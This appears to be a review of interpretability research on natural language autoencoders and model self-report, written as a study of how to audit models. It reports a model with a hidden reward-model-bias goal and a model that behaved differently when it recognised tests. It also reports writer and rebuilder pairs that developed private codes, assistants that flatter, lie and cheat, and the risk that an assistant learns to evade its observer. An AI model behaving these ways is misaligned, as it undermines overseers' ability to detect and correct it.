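In a typical success without access to the training data, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate, and read descriptions of the activations in the reply. Some described the choice as a known reward model bias. The sparse autoencoder had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. Agents did better with only the first-stage documents than with all the training data, because they assumed the problem came from later training and searched there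 first.

This is the clearest case in which the natural language autoencoder outperformed the alternatives, but the conditions favoured it in some ways. Its writer and rebuilder started as copies of the altered model, so they had already learned about the invented study. An auditor could also start from copies of a real model, and the researchers see this as a strength, but it makes it hard to tell how much of a description came from the activation and how much from what the writer had already learned.

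The choice of layer also mattered. The researchers read a layer near the middle, where earlier work had found a feature for reward model biases. Descriptions from an autoencoder trained on a later layer mentioned individual habits but not the motive. An auditor who did not know where to look might have chosen the wrong layer. The autoencoder also did not help agents find significantly more of the habits, and even with it they failed to identify the motive in at least 85 per cent of runs without training data.

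Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether learning to describe activations prepares a model to answer questions about them. They fine-tuned writers from several stages of training on LatentQA's questions, and all of them beat a copy of Opus 4.6 fine-tuned on the questions without this earlier training. But writers that had been through reinforcement learning on reconstruction sometimes did worse than those that had only had the warm start. A simpler preparation, training the model to reproduce the text before an activation, often worked just as well and took less compute.

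### Three views of what interpretability research should aim for

Jacob Steinhardt, a co-author of *LatentQA* and *Predictive Concept Decoders*, argues that researchers should train such assistants on a large scale. He presents this as an answer to two other views, one pragmatic and one ambitious.

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind explain that they gave up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks because progress was disappointing and most existing techniques struggled with the behaviour of modern models. They now choose a practical problem, find a task that measures progress on it, and try the simplest methods first.

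Their own work on sparse autoencoders persuaded them. In 2024 they kept reducing the reconstruction error but could not tell how useful a lower error was. They learned more from testing whether classifiers built on the features performed better on unfamiliar data, and mostly these classifiers did not. Their example of success is a safety test of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misbehaviour had fallen to zero, apparently because it recognised the tests. Researchers at Anthropic used one pair of prompts to find a direction that represented being tested, without understanding the rest of the model. When they subtracted this direction, the rate rose to about 8 per cent.

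Gao (2025), in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, defends trying to understand networks fully. He compares testing behaviour to debugging by printing a few values at a time, which can leave a programmer with a mistaken picture that a proper debugger would correct at once. He also expects future AI to differ greatly from today's, and thinks a method is more likely to keep working if people know why it works. He answers the objection that such research lacks clear measures by pointing out that current methods score zero on the strictest tests, which leaves plenty of progress to measure. As an example of progress, he cites circuits made of about six small parts, where a 2022 circuit for a similarly complex behaviour had over two dozen much larger ones, but the new circuits come from models specially trained to be simple.

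A published reply to Gao objects that a large model contains more detail than any person could hold in mind. Fully answering even one question would require ruling out hidden structure elsewhere in the model that might change the answer.

Steinhardt accepts part of both views, but thinks the pragmatists pay too little attention to how networks build complex computations from simpler ones, and that the ambitious programme is indirect and may be impossible. He proposes training an AI assistant to do the work of understanding instead. Researchers would choose a task that the assistant can do well only by learning how the target network works, train the assistant on large amounts of data, and use a bottleneck or an extra reward to make its knowledge accessible to people. More computing power should then produce better explanations.

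On this view, a short list of concepts is useful because people can inspect it, whether or not the concepts are the network's real units. Huang and colleagues add that if a person replaced the decoder, training would favour concepts that people understand. The language model used as the decoder is still a rough substitute for a person, as the sparse autoencoder's better descriptions of injected concepts suggest.

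Huang and colleagues write that an assistant's competence "implies understanding" of the target's internal structure, but whether it does depends on the task. In the first stage of their training, the decoder predicts the next words of a web page, which it could do fairly well by recovering the preceding words from the activations. Training the decoder to match the target's own predictions instead gave slightly worse results. Some of the other tasks they propose fit the argument better. One would reward an assistant for switching off the neurons behind a described behaviour without disturbing other behaviour, which it could not do just by recovering the input.

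## How longer training changes the descriptions

As a natural language autoencoder trains longer, its fraction of variance explained (FVE) keeps rising, but two studies from late 2026 found that its descriptions get worse in some of the ways that matter to a human reader. Training rewards only what helps the rebuilder. These results only partly fit Steinhardt's expectation that more computing power produces better explanations, which would mean that descriptions improve with longer training.

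### Usefulness, support and writing

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, retrained autoencoders for three open models, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 3 12B and Apertus 8B, and tested the descriptions every 100 training steps. One language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, acted as three separate judges:

- The usefulness judge saw only the description. It answered questions about the original text, such as its topic or tense, picked the true continuation from ten candidates, and predicted whether the target model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification.
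- The support judge saw the description and the text that the target model had read. It split the description into single claims and marked each as supported, contradicted or unsupported.
- The writing judge saw only the description and counted unclear wording, internal contradictions and needless repetition.

One text stated that Jonn Hart is the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The Qwen description gave his real name as Kristopher Ellis, then as Scott Gellell, then as Tracy Ellzell. A reader would correctly learn that the text reveals someone's real name, but the three names are all wrong and contradict each other.

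The descriptions quickly became more useful. In the hardest test, the judge had to work out from a description who lent the book in "Alice lent Bob a book". The score was the gap between the judge's answers after reading that description and after reading one of "Bob lent Alice a book". A description that mentions only the loan of a book therefore scores zero. The average score rose from 0.6–1.1 nats after the warm start to 1.2–2.4 within a few hundred steps, so the descriptions had become more specific.

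Unsupported claims and writing defects also increased. The researchers combined the two into an index, which correlated with FVE at 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus. These correlations don't prove that better reconstruction causes these problems, because anything that grows steadily during training will correlate with FVE. The share of claims that were unsupported or contradicted ended at around 80 per cent, but it rose by at most 11 percentage points during training, so most of the problem was already there after the warm start.

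The four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models gave similarly mixed results. Using their descriptions, the judge picked the true continuation at least 96 per cent of the time, but 76 to 93 per cent of the claims in those descriptions were either unsupported or contradicted by the source text.

An unsupported claim may still be true of the activation. If the target model had wrongly inferred that a blogger lived in Chicago, a description that mentioned Chicago would be accurate about the model even though the text didn't support it. The support judge also skipped claims about the model's expectations and hidden reasoning, since the text can't confirm them. The error rate is therefore unknown for these claims, which auditors care about most.

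### Skills that improve early and then stall

Bazzani and Mossing tested the descriptions on tasks closer to a real audit. They trained 12 autoencoders for Qwen3-8B with 500 steps of reinforcement learning each, using four recipes and three random starts per recipe.

One group of tasks tested for information the model seems to encode but cannot state: a blogger's age group, the period a piece of prose dates from, and the first language of an essay's writer. For almost all of 32 phrasings of the question, Qwen3-8B answered more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the text. Claude Opus 4.8, given only the text, was much more accurate than Qwen3-8B was with either, so an auditor with a strong model would have gained little from the descriptions on these tasks.

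In another task, Qwen3-8B saw 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square beside each right answer, followed by one with the square beside a wrong answer. When the model got the last question wrong, a judge had to tell from a description of the activation at the last square whether the square had caused the mistake or the model would have made the same mistake without it.

Every score improved sharply in the first 100 steps. After that, the autoencoders kept getting better at naming secret words and injected concepts. Scores for the misleading square and the blogger's age stayed flat. Scores for the historical period and for a mathematics test fell, although reconstruction was still improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest three possible causes:

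- The activation may not contain the information. The question about the square is about what the model would have done without it, and CHIVE had found that reading activations did not help with such predictions. Even Opus 4.8 found bloggers' ages harder to infer than the other two attributes.
- The activation may contain the information, but reporting it may do little for reconstruction. Descriptions are short, so phrases that help the rebuilder can displace phrases that would help an auditor. This would explain the falling scores.
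- Training may reward the information, but the writer may not have learned to report it yet. This would explain the scores that kept rising.

Longer training is a remedy only for the third.

### Unspoken steps in mathematics

In the mathematics test, Qwen3-8B had to answer 4,913 problems with only a number, so it had to do any working internally. The writer produced five descriptions of the activation just before each answer, and a judge checked whether any of them mentioned a technique that could plausibly have led to the answer, such as Vieta's formula. This test is generous because a writer that recovers the problem from the activation can guess a suitable technique, whether or not the model used it.

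The same doubt remains for the released autoencoders on easier competition problems. In one case, Gemma 3 27B gave the slope of the line through (6, 9) and (−1, −5) as 2, and the description contained the formula, the intermediate value 14/7 and the answer, but few descriptions were this coherent.

Wrong answers are more informative, because a guess based on the problem alone would tend towards the right method. Asked for the smallest n for which 2ⁿ − 1 and 2ⁿ + 1 are both composite, Gemma answered 561 instead of 6. The description mentioned pseudoprimes, and 561 is the smallest Carmichael number, a kind of pseudoprime. When researchers edited the description and steered the model with the difference, as in the "rabbit" experiment, Gemma gave the right answer. But this is only weak evidence that the description was right, because Claude Opus 4.7 could guess the mistake without the description,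 and steering vectors taken from other problems also corrected the answer 17 per cent of the time.

### How a false sentence earns a reward

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* distinguishes identifying an activation, which means picking it out from others, from characterising it, which means stating what it does in the model. The paper imagines a description with two parts, first that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and second that it represents the model's decision to soften bad news. The rebuilder may need only those two words. If the writer replaced the second part with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only as much as the new words changed the rebuilt activation, so a false account can score as well as the true one. Changing the activation and watching the model's behaviour would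 distinguish the two accounts, because they predict different effects.

The truth of claims about the text has some influence on the score. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time and found that losing a true claim usually hurt reconstruction more than losing a false one. They therefore expected training to reduce false claims, but the rate stayed flat. The philosophical paper notes that false claims related to the text contributed more to the score than unrelated ones, which suggests that the score rewards closeness to the text even when a claim is false.

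A hypothetical example illustrates how this can preserve false claims. Suppose a text mentions Cornell, and the reconstruction error is 0.22 if the description names Cornell, 0.26 if it names Berkeley and 0.30 if it names no university. Deleting "Cornell" raises the error by 0.08 and deleting "Berkeley" raises it by only 0.04, so the true claim helps reconstruction more. But if the writer can tell from the activation only that the text mentions an American university, naming the wrong one still gives a lower error than naming none.

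In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) replaced each of 1,517 specific claims in descriptions by the released Qwen2.5-7B autoencoder with a false alternative, then rebuilt the activation. Only about 2 per cent of these changes made a clear difference. Paraphrasing a description hardly affected the score, while masking its content words ruined the score, so it seems to depend on the description's general subject. The 2 per cent is a lower bound, because a similar test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28 per cent of the time.

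*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication* (2026) also found that trained autoencoders were poor at distinguishing true accounts from false ones. It conjectures that if a rebuilder responds smoothly to text, changing one claim will barely change the activation it produces, whether or not the change makes the claim false. The paper leaves the proof to later work.

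The rebuilder can also come to rely on false wording. Dingeto trained small autoencoders on stories built from templates, so he knew the true content of every activation. In all five standard runs, the pair developed private codes, which are false words that the reconstruction depended on. The selectors similarly encoded an answer in their choice of features. A rebuilder trained separately mostly ignored the false words but still relied on the true ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of codes in much larger models, though their tests could have missed some. Dingeto's artificial stories may therefore have made codes easier to develop.

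### A true statement that earns nothing

Reconstruction can also fail to reward true information. Lek and colleagues show this with an activation that is equally likely to be any of four arrows of length 1, pointing right (1, 0), left (−1, 0), up (0, 1) or down (0, −1). The rebuilder must guess an arrow of length 1, and its loss is the squared distance between the guess and the actual arrow.

Suppose it has no description and guesses that the arrow points right. The loss is 0 if the arrow points right, 4 if it points left, and 2 if it points up or down, an average of 2. Any other guess has the same average. Now suppose the writer truthfully states that the arrow is horizontal, which rules out two of the four possibilities. A guess of right then has a loss of 0 or 4, which still averages 2, so the writer gains nothing by including this information.

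In general, the lowest possible average loss is

loss = 2 − 2 × |μ|

where μ is the average of all the activations that fit the description. Right and left cancel out, so μ is zero. The statement "the arrow points right or up" also leaves two possibilities, but their average is (0.5, 0.5), which has a length of 0.71, and the loss falls to 0.59. Two equally informative statements can thus earn very different rewards.

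### Rewarding the whole range of possibilities

Lek and colleagues designed Flow-NLA to reward this missing information. Its rebuilder receives the description together with a noisy copy of the activation, and has to work out what noise the program added:

noisy copy = a × activation + b × noise, with a² + b² = 1

The reward depends on the total error over many noise levels, from almost pure noise to almost none. Suppose the true arrow points right, but the noisy copy is about equally close to right and up. Without a description, the rebuilder's best estimate falls between them. The word "horizontal" rules out up, so the estimate moves towards the truth and the error falls. Over all noise levels, the reward for the description totals about 0.69 nats, the information needed to halve the possibilities.

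The table compares Flow-NLA with the standard training for the same models.

| Target model | Training | Questions about the text answered correctly | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Writing defects per description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Standard | 79.7% | 83.7% | 1.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Flow-NLA | 80.3% | 71.9% | 0.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Standard | 84.2% | 77.8% | 1.38 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Flow-NLA | 83.8% | 60.8% | 0.89 |
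| Apertus 8B | Standard | 77.5% | 81.3% | 1.50 |
| Apertus 8B | Flow-NLA | 78.4% | 72.8% | 0.75 |

Flow-NLA kept nearly all the usefulness, although it was slightly worse for predicting the behaviour of Qwen and Apertus. It mostly prevented the increase in unsupported claims that standard training causes, and the rate stayed near or below its level after the warm start. More than 60 per cent of claims were still unsupported. The arrow example explains why the new reward can favour true information that the old one ignored, but not why false claims should become rarer. The reward never uses the source text, and Lek and colleagues say its effect on confabulation has to be tested by experiment. They also warn that other differences between the runs make it hard to attribute the whole improvement to the new objective.

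### Paying for true claims

A more direct remedy is to check the claims and reward the true ones. Bazzani and Mossing did this for only the last 50 steps of training. Claude Opus 4.8 compared each description with the preceding text and with four continuations that the model might have written, then scored the description's accuracy from 1 to 9. This score accounted for about half of the variation in reward. The claims became substantially more accurate, and the only clear drawback was some loss of sensitivity to injected concepts.

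When the researchers applied a similar reward throughout training, false claims became rarer mainly because the descriptions became vague. One text invited students to a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The ordinary autoencoder's description mentioned Berkeley and Loyola Chicago, both wrong. The supervised autoencoder produced a description of an academic event, probably at a university, which is accurate but not very informative.

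Even the brief version needs an independent test, because Opus 4.8 both gave the reward and judged the improvement. Claims about the model's inner state didn't affect the reward, because nobody could check them. Training on this reward can therefore make descriptions more informative about the text, but it doesn't directly reward accuracy about the model's reasons.

### More layers and positions

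Bazzani and Mossing also tried giving the writer activations from 28 layers, while the rebuilder still reproduced only one layer's. This writer was better at naming concepts injected in an early layer and at finding some secret words that were easier to read there. Adding a learned summary of earlier positions helped it identify a text's historical period but made little difference on other tests. The full recipe, with both additions and the brief reward for true claims, beat the standard one on most tests. It did not improve results for the misleading square or the blogger's age, as one would expect if the activations contain little about them.

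Extra input can also make it easier for the writer to copy the text. A writer that received activations from 12 consecutive positions quoted an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens word for word, compared with 2.8 for the standard writer. The researchers also trained a rebuilder on only the last 12 tokens of the text, without a description. It reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for the full autoencoder. A writer could therefore achieve most of the autoencoder's reconstruction quality by quotation alone, although the 12-position writer did not score worse on the audit tasks.

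Describing every token of a long conversation takes a lot of computation, so the researchers tried averaging activations over a stretch of text first. The best length depended on what they were looking for. Secret words showed up mainly at the start of a reply, so averaging diluted them. Signs that the model represented a fact as invented were spread over the whole invented passage, so they became easier to detect as the stretch grew, up to the length of the passage.

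### Making the target model easier to read

Dingeto argues that changes to the writer or rebuilder are not enough. When he rewarded a writer for claims that mattered to reconstruction, it raised its score by regrouping its sentences but did no better in a separate audit. He also trained a target model to move its activations closer to their own reconstructions. The model predicted text as well as before, but its activations lost details that a simple classifier could previously read.

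His alternative, RECAP, changes the target model in a different way. While the model trains, small linear classifiers read one of its layers and try to identify chosen facts about the text, such as which of 64 words have appeared recently. Training minimises

loss = error in predicting text + w × error of the classifiers

so the model learns to keep these facts in an easily readable form. The facts come from the text itself, which gives the model no reward for developing a code with a rebuilder. All the results below come from new classifiers trained afterwards.

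In the template stories, fresh writers then stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time, and the codes disappeared. The test on Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model, was less decisive. The new classifiers detected the 64 words very reliably, with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99 against 0.77 to 0.80 for an ordinary version of the model, and text prediction did not clearly worsen. But only 44 per cent of the words that a new writer named had appeared in the text, up from 6 per cent for the ordinary model. Dingeto tried several changes, including a larger rebuilder and a direct reward for truth, but none closed the gap between what the activation contained and what the writer reported.

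The classifiers are therefore more useful as a check on the writer. Dingeto had a program swap a true word in a description for a false one, choosing the swap that best preserved the reconstruction score. This removed about 87 per cent of the drop in score that a false word would normally cause. The classifier on the RECAP model still distinguished true words from false ones with an AUROC of 0.95, while the one on the ordinary model did no better than chance.

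The method made only the chosen words easier to check, and the effect wore off within a few hundred steps of further training without the classifiers. Covering 512 words noticeably worsened text prediction. An auditor also has to know in advance which facts will matter. Swapping the activations that contained the chosen content barely changed the model's behaviour, which shows that a fact can be readable without the model using it.

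### Training on the outcomes of experiments

Researchers can avoid reconstruction by training a model to answer questions about behaviour for which they have checked the answers. Karvonen and colleagues turned CHIVE's experiments into such questions. Each question includes one of the model's own earlier conversations and asks whether a particular edit to the prompt would change its behaviour. CHIVE has already run the edited prompt, so the right answer is known.

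Qwen3-8B was trained on about 37,000 questions based on experiments designed by Claude Opus. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B was trained on about 40,000 questions based on experiments it had designed itself, so any improvement in the larger model could not have come from imitating a stronger model.

The first transfer test used hints, which the training had not targeted. A hint might be the user's own opinion on a moral dispute, or a note on a multiple-choice question stating that a Stanford professor favours answer B. The model then had to judge whether its answer would change without the hint. Before training, Qwen3-8B almost always answered yes. After training, on the moral disputes, it answered yes in 82 per cent of the cases where the hint had mattered and 9 per cent of those where it had not. On the multiple-choice questions, the figures were 83 and 53 per cent, so it was still often wrong about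 hints that had not mattered. The larger model rarely made that mistake, but after training it recognised only 11 per cent of the influential hints in the moral disputes and 45 per cent in the multiple-choice questions.

The second test used new CHIVE experiments, some of them on conversations from Petri, the automated auditing program. Both models improved substantially and came within 0.03 AUROC of Claude Opus 4.8, which had only read the same conversations. The training transferred well, but this does not require any special self-knowledge. In another experiment, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B were each trained on questions about itself and on questions about the other. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself.

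An auditor can answer any of these questions by running the edit, so an explanation would be more valuable if it named a cause the auditor had not suspected. Karvonen and colleagues trained the same models to write such explanations, with weaker results. The larger model's accuracy at judging whether a hint had influenced it rose from 59 to 68 per cent, while the smaller model's did not improve. The explanations helped weak language models predict the outcomes of the new experiments but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. Reconstruction encourages this kind of error, and training on checked reports had not prevented it.

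### A separate observer inside the model

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) combines questions about behaviour with access to the model's internals. Its researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B a new role, the observer, which uses the same weights as the assistant and answers questions about it. Training had two stages:

1. The observer learned to predict what the assistant would do with a prompt, and to recognise hidden instructions behind a reply, such as an order to talk like a pirate.
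2. It then practised reasoning before it answered, on multiple-choice questions about the assistant's future replies and on experiments like CHIVE's.

Additional training kept the assistant's behaviour close to the original. The researchers then tested the observer on five kinds of problem it had not trained on, including flattery, lying under pressure, and cheating on programming tasks.

| Method | Average AUROC |
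|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
| Same training, applied to the assistant without a separate role | 0.877 |
| Training the assistant to be honest | 0.864 |
| More capable outside model that reads the conversation | 0.828 |
| Activation oracle | 0.796 |
| Asking the assistant | 0.776 |

These scores come from answers given without reasoning. When the observer reasoned before answering, the second stage of training raised its score from 0.719 to 0.823, about the same as the score of a much larger outside model.

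The researchers believe that sharing weights gives the observer information that outsiders lack. They trained two larger models on the same data about Qwen, which scored only 0.684 and 0.647. But both did far worse than the outside model in the table, which had no such training, so they may have been poor monitors. The gap between 0.907 and 0.828 is a fairer estimate of the observer's advantage, though it also includes the benefit of the training. Karvonen and colleagues found no advantage for models that predicted themselves, so it is still uncertain whether shared weights help.

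Unexpectedly, the assistant itself became easier to monitor. Asking it about its behaviour gave an average AUROC of 0.892, up from 0.776, and every other baseline method also improved on average. The researchers could not tell whether its behaviour, its willingness to report or its internal representations had changed. They advise developers not to train an assistant on the observer's reports, because the assistant might learn to evade the observer.

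The tests covered a single model, and the programming test had only 40 cases. All the tests used yes-or-no questions. The observer can also explain the assistant's behaviour in its own words, but the researchers have not measured how accurate those explanations are.
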